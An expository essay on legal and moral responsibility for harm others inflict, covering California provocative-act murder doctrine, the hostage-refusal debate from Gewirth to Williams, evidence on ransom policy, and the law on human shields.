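If the guard had killed Doyle instead, Finch and Moss would not be guilty of murder, assuming they had done nothing to provoke the guard. In *People v. Antick* (1975), the California Supreme Court reasoned that a robber who provokes his own death has not killed another person, so he has committed no homicide for which his accomplices could be liable. That is logical enough, but it makes the verdict depend on the guard's aim. Traynor objected to the Pennsylvania rule for the same reason.

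### When the robber takes a shield

Doyle shot at the guard on the spur of the moment. A robber who holds someone in front of him has arranged in advance for that person to suffer if anyone shoots at him, so he is much more like the arrangers in the earlier cases than Doyle is.

American courts were convicting such people long before *Gilbert*. In *Pizano v. Superior Court*, Clark (1978) describes a Texas case from 1900, *Taylor v. State*, which is unrelated to the liquor store case. Robbers trying to hold up a train used a man as a shield, and a passenger resisting them shot him by accident. The Texas court held the robbers responsible for his murder because they had "put deceased in a dangerous place" for their own purposes, whether or not he died. In *Wilson v. State* (1934), men robbing an Arkansas bank realised people outside had discovered them and took a teller out with them. A lawman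 shot at the robbers and killed the teller. The court said they had wanted him as a "breastwork", or had perhaps thought nobody would shoot for fear of hitting him.

*Pizano* was a harder case because the man who fired did not know that a robber was using a hostage as a shield. Two men forced their way into a house and robbed Mr Vaca and Miss Coverdell. A neighbour, Mr Cuna, took a rifle and kicked the door partly open. He saw two men, one with a pistol, and went back to wait on his porch. The robbers thought he was a policeman. One of them, Esquivel, twisted Vaca's arm behind his back, pointed the pistol at him and said he would shoot him if the police intervened. When they came out, Cuna fired at Esquivel, not realising that Vaca was there, and killed Vaca. He said he had fired "because they were robbing" and "because the police didn't arrive".

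Pizano, the alleged accomplice, had a good argument under *Gilbert* that Cuna must have fired to stop the robbery, since he could not have been responding to the use of a shield he hadn't seen. The court agreed about Cuna's reasons but decided that the response test did not suit shield cases. Taking a hostage normally makes people hold their fire, and the robber counts on that. But Clark wrote that one purpose of a shield is to deter hostile fire and "the other is to absorb it". The robber knows that somebody may shoot anyway, perhaps a sharpshooter with a good angle, an officer aiming at his accomplice, or a man like Cuna who cannot see the hostage.

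The court therefore let prosecutors try Pizano for murder. A separate jury had already convicted Esquivel of first-degree murder. Chief Justice Bird dissented because she thought a murder of this kind could only be second-degree. The statute reserved the first degree for certain kinds of killing, including those committed in a robbery, and the majority accepted that Cuna had killed to stop a robbery. The majority answered that taking Vaca as a shield, the act that made the killing a murder, was part of the robbery.

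*Pizano* is a better guide to pre-arranged harm than *Gilbert*. Most people who set off a trap do so because they want to stop the agent, not because of the trap. They either don't know about the trap or have reason to hold back because of it. Eaton, for example, did not disable Davis Lu's account in response to his program. If the law convicted arrangers only when the trap had provoked the person who set it off, arrangers who hid their traps well would escape conviction.

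### A revenge killing

Baxter (2001), in *People v. Cervantes*, found that a killing was too independent a response to attribute to the man who provoked it. Cervantes, a member of the Highland Street gang, insulted a woman at a birthday party given by another gang, the Alley Boys. One of the hosts drew a gun and threatened him, and Cervantes drew his own. When Richard Linares, another of the Alley Boys, tried to separate them, Cervantes shot him through the arm and chest. Linares survived. A minute or two later, some of the Alley Boys recognised Hector Cabrera, a Highland Street member, driving away, and at least five people shot at him. Cabrera died, and a jury had convicted Cervantes of murdering him.

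The California Supreme Court held that no reasonable jury could have found proximate cause. The gunmen chose a man who had not taken part in the quarrel and murdered him. They were not defending themselves or shooting back at Cervantes, who had apparently already fled, and there was no direct evidence that they had seen him shoot Linares. Baxter quoted Hart and Honoré's formula about free, deliberate and informed acts, which fits the acts of these killers far better than those of a police officer under fire.

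The court did not explain very clearly why the killing was independent. Baxter stated the general rule that an intervening act must be unforeseeable and extraordinary to relieve the first person of responsibility. But the prosecution's gang expert had testified that a quick revenge attack on Cervantes or another member of his gang was exactly what one would expect, and the lower court had found that persuasive. The better explanation is that the killers were themselves committing murder. Cervantes had given them a motive, but they had no need to shoot anyone, unlike the police who faced the emergency Gilbert had created.

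Baxter contrasted the killers with people who barely choose. In *People v. Roberts* (1992), a prisoner bleeding from 11 stab wounds grabbed a knife, chased one of his attackers up a flight of stairs and stabbed a guard to death. The court described him as unconscious at the time, and thought a jury could hold the attackers responsible for the guard's death as well. It also discussed a Florida driver who accelerated while ducking bullets and ran over a pedestrian. The gunman was guilty of manslaughter, but would not have been if the driver had gone on for several miles, still upset, before hitting somebody.

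### Whose malice?

Moss, the driver in the pharmacy robbery, neither fired a shot nor knew that Doyle would. For more than forty years California could convict him anyway. Under *Gilbert* it was enough that one robber had acted with malice while carrying out the common plan, and his accomplices shared the guilt whatever was in their own minds. In the liquor store case, Taylor's guilt depended so heavily on Daniels that when another jury acquitted Daniels, the court barred prosecutors from using Daniels's conduct against Taylor. (It gave up that rule in 2010.)

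In *People v. Concha* (2009), four men attacked Jimmy Lee Harris, and one of them started to stab him. Harris fought back with a pocketknife and killed one of the attackers, Max Sanchez. The California Supreme Court held that a defendant can be responsible for an accomplice's acts, but that an accomplice's malice can no longer make him guilty of murder; he must have acted with malice himself. For a first-degree conviction on the theory the court was considering, he must also have personally planned to kill. FindLaw's *"Provocative Act" Doctrine Narrowed in California Murder Case* (2009) pointed out that a plan to kill Harris was enough, even if the defendant did not want his partner dead.

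The court applied the rule in *Gonzalez*. Perla Gonzalez organised an ambush of Canas, who had been quarrelling with her brother, at the corner where he picked up his daughter. Her boyfriend, Fernando Morales, stabbed Canas in the face but began to lose the fight, so she cocked a rifle and handed it to Morales. Canas was shot three times as the two men struggled for the rifle, then got hold of it and shot Morales dead. The judge's instruction to the jury was muddled about whose planning counted, but the Supreme Court upheld Gonzalez's first-degree murder conviction because the evidence that she had planned to kill Canas was so strong.

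People already in prison under the old rule needed the legislature to act. Senate Bill 1437 (2018) barred courts from imputing malice to someone "based solely on his or her participation in a crime", except under a narrower felony murder rule. It let prisoners ask for a new sentence only if they had been convicted of felony murder or under a related rule about the natural and probable consequences of a crime. Senate Bill 775 (2021) extended this option to people convicted under any other theory that imputed malice in the same way.

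Courts then disagreed about whether provocative act murder was such a theory. Timothy Antonelli had helped rob a New Year's party in Ojai in 1991. He had left the house before a guest got hold of his accomplice Ron Brown's gun and killed Brown with it, and a jury convicted Antonelli of first-degree murder. An appeal court refused to reconsider his sentence because it held that provocative act murder required personal malice. In *People v. Lee*, another court reviewed the older cases and found that provocative act murder had not required personal malice before *Concha*.

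In *People v. Antonelli* (Groban, April 2025), the California Supreme Court agreed with the *Lee* court and held that people convicted before *Concha* are not automatically barred from resentencing, and that judges should check what the jury in each case was told. It did not order Antonelli's release or a new hearing. A judge had already found, on his first petition, that he was a major participant in the robbery who acted with reckless indifference to life, and the Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether that finding blocked a second attempt. Antonelli argued that such a finding supports only felony murder, which cannot apply when a victim does the killing.

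The ruling has helped fewer people than it might seem to. In *People v. Cunningham* (July 2025), the California Court of Appeal denied relief to a robber who had stood up through the open roof of a car and fired at the police, who shot back and killed his partner. His jury had to find that he personally did something he knew was dangerous to life, so his conviction did not rest on imputed malice. In *People v. Venancio* (September 2025), the Court of Appeal denied relief to a man who had pleaded no contest five months after *Concha*, because his conviction must have rested on his own malice. The court also thought the theory could apply even though nobody knew whether a neighbour or one of the robbers had fired the fatal shot.

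The reasoning in *Venancio* is rather formal, since no jury decides what was in the mind of a man who pleads without a trial. A judge had found in 2024 that Venancio acted with malice, but the appeal court did not rely on that finding. Groban also left open whether someone in Moss's position can be guilty if he had malice but neither committed nor helped with the provocative act.

### Does it punish people for what others choose?

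Critics say that the doctrine makes punishment depend on how the victim happens to respond. Traynor's objection to felony murder seems to apply to his own doctrine, because two robbers can shoot at two guards with the same intent and only one of the guards may shoot back and kill somebody. The difference in punishment can be large. Kenny Lee and his accomplice Choi pointed guns at a security guard outside a video store in Los Angeles County, Choi fired, and the guard shot Choi dead. Lee received 28 years to life for Choi's murder. His other convictions, including the attempted murder of the guard, carried 16 years and four months, which is presumably all he would have served if the guard had missed.

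In *People v. Harrison* (1959), a California Court of Appeal case, an employee shooting at robbers accidentally killed his own boss. Defence counsel raised a different objection, asking how the killing, if lawful for the employee, could become unlawful when the court attributed it to someone else.

The second objection is easier to answer, because whether a killing is lawful depends on what each person was entitled to do. The nurse with the switched bottles commits no crime, although the poisoner is guilty of murder. Likewise, Doyle had no right to put the pharmacy guard in a position where he had to shoot back, even though the guard was entitled to do so.

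The objection about luck is stronger, but luck matters throughout homicide law. A man who shoots at his enemy is guilty of murder if he kills him, but only of attempted murder if the enemy happens to bend down and the shot misses. Anyone who objects to Doyle's conviction because he could not control the guard should probably object to that difference too. Doyle also had some control, because he could have left without shooting. He is punished for his own act and for a result he made likely, whereas the old rule also punished Moss for Doyle's malice. That was the critics' strongest argument, and *Concha* largely conceded it.

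### The person who fired

These convictions don't show that stoppers are generally blameless. Ordinarily, a jury can convict the provoker of murder only if it thinks the other person responded reasonably, so cases with unreasonable responses don't usually lead to such convictions. Perla Gonzalez argued that Canas had gone beyond self-defence because Morales had turned to run when Canas fired at least three times in his direction, emptying the rifle. The jury disagreed. If it had accepted her argument, she might have escaped the murder conviction, and Canas might have been held responsible for the killing.

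Calling a response reasonable in this sense means only that it does not relieve the provoker of responsibility. It is easy to defend Carpenter's first shot, at a man pointing a revolver at him, but not his second, at an unarmed man running away with a bag. The court did not need to judge the second shot because Washington was the one on trial.

*Pizano* leaves even more open the question of whether the stopper acted rightly, because the court dropped the response test for shields. It allowed the murder charge to go ahead without deciding whether Cuna should have fired at men who were leaving and were not pointing a gun at him. Vaca's family could have accepted all of the court's reasoning about the robbers and still thought that Cuna should have made sure who was coming through the door.

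## Is someone who refuses a hostage-taker to blame for what happens to the hostages?

In most of the killings described so far, someone other than the arranger fired the fatal shot. But many hostage-takers threaten to do the killing themselves if their demands are refused. A hostage-taker who carries out that threat is plainly a murderer. He chooses to kill after the refusal, and a court needs no special rule to connect him with the death. It is much less clear whether the person who refused, and could have saved the hostages by giving in, is also to blame.

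### Abrams and his mother

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth defended the refuser with a deliberately extreme example in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), which Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992). Terrorists who have obtained nuclear weapons kidnap a leading scientist, show him the weapons and release him so that he can confirm they are real. They then announce that they will bomb a large city unless one of its residents, a young lawyer named Abrams, publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several other prominent residents, so their threat is credible. They say they want to show their power and expose their opponents' morality as a pretence.

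Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son. Gewirth would say the same if the terrorists had named a stranger as the victim. But thousands of people in the city also have a right to life, and Abrams seems to violate it by refusing.

Gewirth finds some familiar defenses of Abrams inadequate. One is that Abrams foresees the deaths in the city without intending them, but a manufacturer who puts carcinogenic additives in food doesn't intend the deaths he causes either, and he is still responsible for them. Another is that Abrams only lets the residents die, but someone who lets a man drown when he could have thrown him a rope is still to blame. A third is that respect for persons comes before avoiding bad consequences, but Gewirth finds it hard to see how Abrams respects thousands of people by letting them die when he could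 have saved them.

Gewirth relies instead on the *principle of the intervening action*. Suppose A does or fails to do something, and C suffers a harm, Z, as a result, but another person, B, acts in between. B's action removes A's moral responsibility for Z if B knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's reason, which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) quotes, is that B's action is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is "the sufficient condition of Z as it actually occurs".

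Abrams's refusal leads to the deaths of the city's residents only because the terrorists then choose to bomb them, knowing exactly what they are doing. Gewirth therefore holds the terrorists, not Abrams, responsible for the deaths. The residents keep their right to life, and the terrorists violate it. Gewirth adds that it would be a fallacy to infer that the deaths must be justified because the refusal was justified and the deaths resulted from it.

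Gewirth also applies the principle to Martin Luther King Jr. People repeatedly told King that he was morally responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth answers that King's opponents were responsible, because they intervened with violence.

Gewirth wanted Abrams to refuse, but he also wanted Abrams and the authorities to try to talk to the terrorists, take their grievances seriously and search for the weapons. He added that people who make such threats may drop the bomb anyway or make another demand, as Hitler did when he turned to Poland after Czechoslovakia. This advice is sensible and makes the example less stark, but it doesn't settle it, because Gewirth's view would still require Abrams to refuse if talking and searching both failed.

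### Do we answer for whatever we could have prevented?

The opposing view comes from *consequentialism*, the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have had better consequences. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether a death results from something I do, something I fail to do, or someone else's reaction to either. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams called this idea *negative responsibility*, meaning that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we bring about ourselves. On that view, Abrams would be responsible for the destruction of a city.

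This view is partly right. A man who withholds a rope from someone drowning is to blame even though he didn't put anyone in the water, and the death is no less bad for the victim because it resulted from an omission. But Williams thought that holding us *equally* responsible for everything we could prevent ignores the difference between what a person does and what other people do.

Bernard Williams invented the case of Jim, a botanist who wanders into the square of a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. In honour of the visit, the soldiers' captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one captive himself. Otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty, as they had planned before he arrived. Utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism in which the right act is the one that maximises everyone's well-being, clearly requires Jim to shoot.

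Williams objected that it makes the answer too easy. If Jim refuses and the soldiers kill the captives, it is misleading to say that Jim produced those deaths through the soldiers, because they have plans of their own and decide to carry them out. If Jim must always adjust his conduct to prevent the worst thing anybody else is planning, the people with the worst plans get to decide how he lives. In a passage Gewirth quotes, the English philosopher Philippa Foot similarly complained that anyone who wanted us to do wrong would only have to threaten to do something worse himself.

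Williams supposed that Jim probably ought to shoot, though people often remember him as saying that Jim should refuse. He was attacking the claim that counting the dead is enough to show that Jim should shoot. His argument gives Gewirth less help than one might expect, because someone can reject negative responsibility and still think that a particular refusal was wrong.

The American philosopher Alan Donagan, a defender of absolute moral rules, thought that Jim should refuse, partly because Jim can't know what the captain will do. In *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases* (1981), McConnell answers that the captives can't know either, and that each of them desperately wants Jim to accept because it is plainly their best chance. Donagan had also suggested that cavers trapped by rising water could justifiably blow up a companion stuck in the entrance, because they would all have agreed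 to such a rule before going in. McConnell asks why an agreement nobody made should justify that killing when the captives' real agreement does not justify Jim's killing one of them.

The point is good against Donagan, but it doesn't apply to Abrams. Every captive will die if Jim refuses, so whichever one he shoots loses very little. Abrams's mother hasn't agreed to anything, and she would be safe if her son refused, unless she lives in the city.

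Donagan also distinguished whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it was culpable. McConnell describes Donagan's example of two English seamen, lost at sea and starving, who killed a dying boy and lived on his body until a ship found them. Donagan thought they acted wrongly but deserved little or no blame because their circumstances were so extreme. Someone who agrees with Gewirth that Abrams must refuse could likewise think that Abrams would act wrongly by giving in but deserve little or no blame.

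### Kant's murderer at the door

In "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" (1797), Immanuel Kant considers a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant says you must not lie even then, which has struck most readers as absurd. He also says that if you tell the truth and the murderer finds and kills your friend, the death is an accident that nobody may impute to you. But suppose you say your friend has gone out, and he has in fact slipped out through a window without your knowledge. The murderer may then leave, meet him in the street and kill him. Kant thinks this death can be imputed to you because you lied.

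On this view, someone who does their duty is not responsible for the bad results, but someone who departs from it is responsible for any that follow. The second claim is very harsh, since a person who lied to save a friend and had terrible luck is not much like a killer. The first is more appealing, and people who refuse hostage-takers often say something like it when they insist that they only did what they had to do.

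Kant's rule clears the refuser of blame only if refusing was their duty, and the rule cannot be used to prove that it was. A police chief who says "I had to refuse, so I am not to blame for the deaths" still has to explain why he had to refuse. Gewirth's principle seems to avoid this gap because it depends only on who acted last, what they knew and what they intended, not on what anybody's duty was.

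### A song on the radio

Suppose a man takes six customers hostage in a bank and says he will shoot one at noon unless the local radio station plays a particular song. The station manager believes him but refuses to play the song because she finds it vulgar, and at noon he shoots a hostage.

Gewirth's principle implies that she bears no responsibility for the death, because the gunman acted after her refusal, knew what he was doing and intended to kill. But she could have saved a life with three minutes of airtime, so she clearly bears some responsibility.

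Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, notes for a course on human rights, tested the principle by asking what it implies when Abrams refuses a much less important demand. He argued that if the principle fails there, we can't assume that it succeeds in the case of Abrams's mother. Some students who discussed the argument in 2022 suggested limiting the principle to cases in which yielding would violate somebody's rights. The notes from Pomona College question the reason for that restriction. The gunman in the bank kills just as deliberately as the terrorists do, so if a deliberate killing removes all responsibility from the person who refused, it should do so in both cases.

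Gewirth himself agreed that if someone threatens to kill innocent hostages unless we break a fairly unimportant promise, we should obviously break it. His reason was that rights matter more when they protect things a person needs more in order to act at all, so a right to life outranks a right that somebody keep a minor promise. His answer is correct, but he reached it without the principle of the intervening action. The ranking also largely settles Abrams's case. The mother's right to life is as important as the residents', and Gewirth says that we may not protect one right by violating another that is at least as important. Anyone who accepts this already has a reason to think Abrams should refuse, whoever acts last.

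The principle also gives the wrong result if Abrams gives in. The terrorists' threat is then the earlier act, and Abrams is the later person who knows the circumstances and intends the harm. Taken literally, the principle removes the terrorists' responsibility for his mother's death and leaves Abrams with all of it, even though, as the students pointed out, the terrorists forced the choice on him.

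This second fault is easier to repair. Gewirth cites Hart and Honoré in support of his principle, but he leaves out their condition that the later act be free, and a man whose city is threatened with a nuclear bomb is not free in their sense. If Gewirth had kept that condition, the terrorists would have remained responsible for what they forced Abrams to do. The condition would not help with the radio station, though, since nobody is forcing the gunman to shoot.

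Threats from nature are another difficulty for the principle, because a flood or a disease is not an intervening agent. If the manager ignored a request to broadcast a flood warning and someone drowned, the principle would not excuse her. It is hard to believe that she would be badly at fault in that case but entirely innocent if the threat came from a gunman.

*Another Look at Moral Blackmail* (1984), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, compares threats with natural dangers more generally. It concludes that the two kinds of case have the same structure, except that with a threat we are predicting what a person will freely do. This difference can give the manager reasons to refuse, because a gunman, unlike a river, may be bluffing, change his mind, or learn that threats work. But she can't rely on those reasons if she is sure that he will shoot and that nobody will copy him.

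Michael Zimmerman's "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) attacks the general idea that a later person's free choice relieves an earlier person of moral responsibility. Zimmerman seems right. The gunman is fully to blame for the murder, and the manager is still to blame for letting it happen.

### Who is to blame, and who had to give in

The principle of the intervening action conflates the claim that the hostage-taker is to blame for the deaths with the claim that the person who refused him had no duty to yield. The first claim is nearly always true, and people tend to offer it as proof of the second. The bank example shows that it isn't proof, because the gunman is a murderer and the manager still should have played the song.

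Philosophers call what the gunman does to her *moral blackmail*, which is also the title of another article McConnell published in 1981. *Moral Blackmail and the Family* (2016) defines it as forcing someone to do something by changing her circumstances so that doing anything else would be morally wrong. On this definition, the blackmailer succeeds only if he gives his victim a real duty. Before the gunman walked into the bank, the manager could play whatever she liked. It would be strange if his guilt released her from the duty, because creating that duty was part of what he did wrong.

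If Gewirth is right that it would still be wrong for Abrams to torture his mother after the threat, then the terrorists tried to blackmail him in this sense and failed.

Whether someone has a duty to yield depends largely on who would lose something by it and how much they would lose. The manager would lose three minutes and a little dignity. If the gunman had demanded her life savings, she would have had a much better excuse for refusing. If he had told the police to hand over a witness for him to kill, they should have refused, even with six hostages in the bank, because they would be giving him an innocent person to murder.

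In *Moral Coercion* (2014), the philosopher Saba Bazargan argues that someone who gives in to such pressure can also be morally liable for the harm they cause to innocent third parties. They might owe compensation, for example. A police chief who handed over the witness could not excuse himself to her family by saying that the gunman had left him no choice.

It is hard to say whether someone who refuses to pay a ransom is to blame if the hostage is harmed. Money seems trivial compared with a life, and most parents would pay whatever they had. But the kidnappers will spend the money, possibly on weapons, and other people may see that the kidnapping worked and try it themselves.

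### Does refusing prevent the next kidnapping?

The usual argument against paying ransoms is that it encourages more kidnapping. Hyatt (2016), in *Granting Concessions and Paying Ransoms to Terrorists*, writes that "no-concessions" policies rest on the hope that terrorists will have no incentive to take hostages if they never get what they demand. According to Boston University's *POV*, the American and British governments say they will not negotiate with terrorists, while France and Spain have implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments.

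Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) give the most specific estimates in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each made concessions, then modelled the number of kidnappings in each group over time, allowing the underlying rate to change at particular points. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

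These large effects support the common-sense view that people do more of what pays. But this was not an experiment. A terrorist group that is growing stronger may both take more hostages and drive harder bargains, and in that case some of the later kidnappings would have happened anyway. Sandler also accepted that refusing to pay does not keep a country's citizens safe. The United States had more kidnap victims than any other country, 84 since 2001, although he thought the number would have been much higher if it had paid.

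Others doubt that the policy deters anyone. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, told a conference in Israel in 2014 that the evidence for deterrence was "meager and unconvincing", The Times of Israel reported. RAND's researchers noted that kidnappers had most often made their demands of foreign governments, which might well have given in whatever the American policy was. Kidnappers are also not always after money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, says that terrorists usually begin with political demands, such as the release of prisoners, and turn to ransom later as a "Plan B". The Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it asked for money.

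In a 2017 report for the think tank New America, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman examined more than a thousand kidnappings of Westerners since 2001. They found no sign that kidnappers disproportionately chose people whose governments paid. But jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union and only 25 per cent of the Americans. Some of that gap may reflect which groups took the Americans and why, since a group that wants to kill an American on camera is not holding the hostage for ransom.

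The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Brandt and his colleagues studied whether successful bargaining leads to more kidnapping, while the New America report examined whose citizens kidnappers pick. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find and work out later who might pay, each ransom increases the danger to everyone, and no country can protect its own people by refusing. A country that refuses then makes travellers from everywhere slightly safer, while its own hostages suffer the consequences.

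### May a government let today's hostages die to protect others?

International Affairs Review's *How Much are Americans Worth?* (2015) says that the American government, by refusing to pay, "intentionally leaves the fate of American hostages to their captors". This troubles people even when they believe the numbers behind the deterrence argument. The people the policy might save are unknown and safe at home for now, while the hostage is a known person whose family may be able to raise the money. Her parents could reasonably ask why their daughter should die so that someone else's daughter is less likely to be kidnapped.

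One version of the objection is that the government, by refusing, uses the hostage merely as a means to other people's safety. Gewirth, following Kant, says nobody may use a person that way. I don't think the refusal alone counts as using her merely as a means.

Refusing to pay a ransom deters kidnapping because the kidnappers get no money, and it would deter just as well if the hostage escaped that night. A government that hoped she would die, to show how firm it was, would be using her.

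That answers only part of the complaint, because leaving someone to die can be wrong without using them, as when a man with a rope walks away. The government needs a positive reason for not helping, and the best one is that future victims have the same right to life as she does. If paying for her release would certainly lead to two more deaths, it is hard to see why those two should count for less because nobody knows their names yet. In practice, though, the government must choose between helping a hostage in grave danger now and avoiding a rise in a general risk. A minister can't work out how many people one payment would endanger from an estimate of 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings across a group of countries. It might be several, or none if three other governments have just paid the kidnappers.

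Donagan's argument about the cavers is weaker when applied to this policy. A defender might say that everyone would agree to the policy in advance, before knowing who would be kidnapped, because it lowers the risk for all of them. But the cavers all faced the same danger, whereas aid workers and journalists run nearly all the risk of being kidnapped abroad, and voters who never leave home run almost none. The argument would be much stronger if the journalists themselves asked their governments not to pay.

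The objection is strongest if refusing does not deter anyone, because the hostage's loss then benefits nobody. Even then, a government might have other reasons to refuse. Jenkins doubted that refusal deters, but still thought there were "very sound reasons" for refusing terrorists' demands. A ransom can pay for the next attack, and releasing convicted prisoners undermines the courts. These reasons are much stronger against giving ten million dollars to an armed group than against making a small payment to a local gang or meeting a demand that a newspaper print a statement.

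A government that refuses to pay still owes the hostage whatever else it can do for her, including talking to her captors. It may attempt a rescue, though that is dangerous too, and the American hostage Luke Somers died during one in 2014. It also has to be honest with itself about why it is refusing. A minister with good evidence that payment would put others in danger can defend his decision to her parents, even if they never forgive him. If he refuses because paying would look weak before an election, he is in much the same position as the manager who wouldn't play the song.

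## Does a person who attacks through a human shield share the blame?

An air force that bombs an ammunition store with prisoners chained to the doors kills the prisoners, whereas a government that refuses to pay a ransom does not kill the hostage. The air force's commanders may know beforehand that the prisoners will die. Whoever chained them there is the arranger, the air force is the stopper, and the prisoners' deaths are the pre-arranged harm. The laws of war forbid what the arranger did. They also limit what the attacker may do in response, but governments and scholars disagree about whether the limit should be looser when the enemy has deliberately put civilians in the way.

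### Who is a human shield?

Bouchié de Belle (2008), in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, defines a human shield as a civilian whom one side places in front of a military target so that his civilian status will deter an attack. *Involuntary* shields have no choice. In 1995, during the siege of Sarajevo, Serbian forces chained United Nations observers to likely targets to deter air strikes, and during the 1991 Gulf War Iraq placed foreign hostages near dams, oil refineries and steel mills. Some involuntary shields never find out that they are shields, such as a family living above a cellar where fighters have hidden rockets in the hope that nobody will bomb a home.

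*Voluntary* shields choose to stand at a potential target. Serbian civilians stood on Belgrade's bridges in 1999 to stop NATO from bombing them. Pacifists travelled to Iraq in 2003, mainly to protect civilian property. The Iraqi government encouraged them to take up positions at refineries and power stations, and they soon left.

Many other civilians are *merely nearby*. They live, work or go to school next to something an enemy may want to destroy, but nobody is using them for protection. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A school can end up beside a base because a town grew around both. But if a government moves its base next to a school to make the base harder to bomb, the pupils become involuntary shields,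 even though they are doing nothing different.

Whether the defending side is using human shields depends on its intent. In *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism*, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general, quotes a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that requires a "specific intent of trying to prevent the targeting" of military objectives. An attacker's photograph of a rocket launcher in a residential street will not show whether the defender put it there for that reason.

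Wartime accusations often involve this question. During the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel alleged that Hamas was storing weapons close to homes, digging tunnels beneath mosques and firing from positions near civilian buildings. Hamas and others argued that Gaza's dense population was mostly to blame for the high number of civilian casualties, according to the American law professor Michael Dorf in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law*. Society and Space's *Human Shielding and Urban Warfare in Israel/Palestine* cites human rights organisations that said Israeli soldiers in 2002 made Palestinian civilians walk in front of them and enter buildings that might contain booby traps. In 2005, Israel's High Court considered a related army procedure in which soldiers used Palestinian neighbours to persuade wanted people to surrender. The court agreed with an earlier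 commentator that using a person as a human shield is "cruel and barbaric".

### What the law asks of each side

The main treaty rules are in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(7) forbids the parties to an international conflict from using the presence or movements of civilians to protect military targets or operations. Bouchié de Belle argues that the ban also covers civilians who volunteer as shields, because it depends on whether the side that benefits intends to use them. If demonstrators camp on a strategically important bridge for weeks and the authorities never try to move them, a court might infer that intention.

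No treaty expressly bans using human shields in civil wars, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime only in international conflicts. Bouchié de Belle thinks the practice is still banned in civil wars under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

Under Article 51(8), one side's violation "shall not release the Parties to the conflict from their legal obligations" towards civilians, so the attacker is still bound by them. The ICRC gives two conditions for an attack that will incidentally harm civilians. The attacker must have taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce the harm, and must not expect it to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The second condition is the rule of proportionality, which covers injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths (Gillard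 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*).

A commander who puts villagers around a missile launcher has broken the law, but the enemy must still work out how many villagers a strike would kill. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, destroying it may be lawful even though some of the villagers will die.

Some experts regard the use of shields as *perfidy*, roughly the betrayal of an enemy's trust in the law's protections, for instance by faking a surrender in order to kill. Bouchié de Belle disagrees, because the shields really are civilians and nobody has deceived the enemy about that. This also matters to the attacker's blame because, unlike the nurse with the switched bottles, he usually knows who is standing there and what his bomb will do to them.

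The United States is not a party to Protocol I, and American officials have long put more of the burden on the defender. Kohelet Policy Forum's *Hamas's Use of Human Shields and Israel's Response* (2024) quotes a 1972 letter to Senator Edward Kennedy from J. Fred Buzhardt, the Defense Department's general counsel. Buzhardt wrote that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and spare them "addresses primarily the Party exercising control over members of the civilian population". The practical argument for this view is that an army holding a town can move its guns or open a road out, while a pilot attacking it can do neither. But Buzhardt wrote "primarily", not "only", so the pilot still has some of the duty.

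### The Pentagon's Law of War Manual

In June 2015 the Defense Department published a *Law of War Manual* for its staff that seemed to reduce a pilot's duties toward human shields. The department wrote that whoever uses shields "assumes responsibility for their injury". It appeared to conclude that harm to shields could never make an attack disproportionate, however many of them died.

Ten days later the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque disputed this position in Just Security, an online law journal. He agreed that people who use shields are responsible for the harm they foresee, but wrote that this does not by itself relieve the people who kill the shields of responsibility. The department had also objected that protecting shields would let an enemy add to an attacker's legal obligations by breaking the law. Haque answered that every attacker is already obliged to avoid excessive harm to civilians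 near a target, whether the civilians are there by chance or because someone forced them to be.

Dunlap defended the Manual. According to a later Just Security article on the dispute, he insisted that it contained all the necessary precautions and argued that Haque's approach would encourage more shielding.

Newton's *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary* reports that the department revised the Manual twice in 2016, on 31 May and 13 December. The December version substantially changed the position on shields. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, that version requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect them. The party that uses shields is still responsible, but the attacker "may share this responsibility if it fails to take feasible precautions".

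This answers the question of shared blame directly but incompletely. An attacker might choose the smallest bomb available, wait for the quietest hour and still expect to kill thirty people in order to destroy a crate of rifles. He has taken precautions, but he is still to blame for going ahead. Another part of the December version covers this case. Haque returned to the subject in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual* and found that harm to shields could now make an attack unlawful under the proportionality rule.

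Haque was less happy with how the new text treated volunteers. It allowed an attacker to consider the defender's responsibility when judging whether harm to voluntary shields was excessive, which might let the attacker kill more of them. Haque also thought the department had left open whether some volunteers lose their protection altogether by taking a direct part in the fighting. But the magazine reports that Jennifer O'Connor, then the department's general counsel, wrote that neither voluntary nor involuntary shields would count as direct participants. Haque complained that the department had scattered its position across several subsections, which may be why the two accounts conflict.

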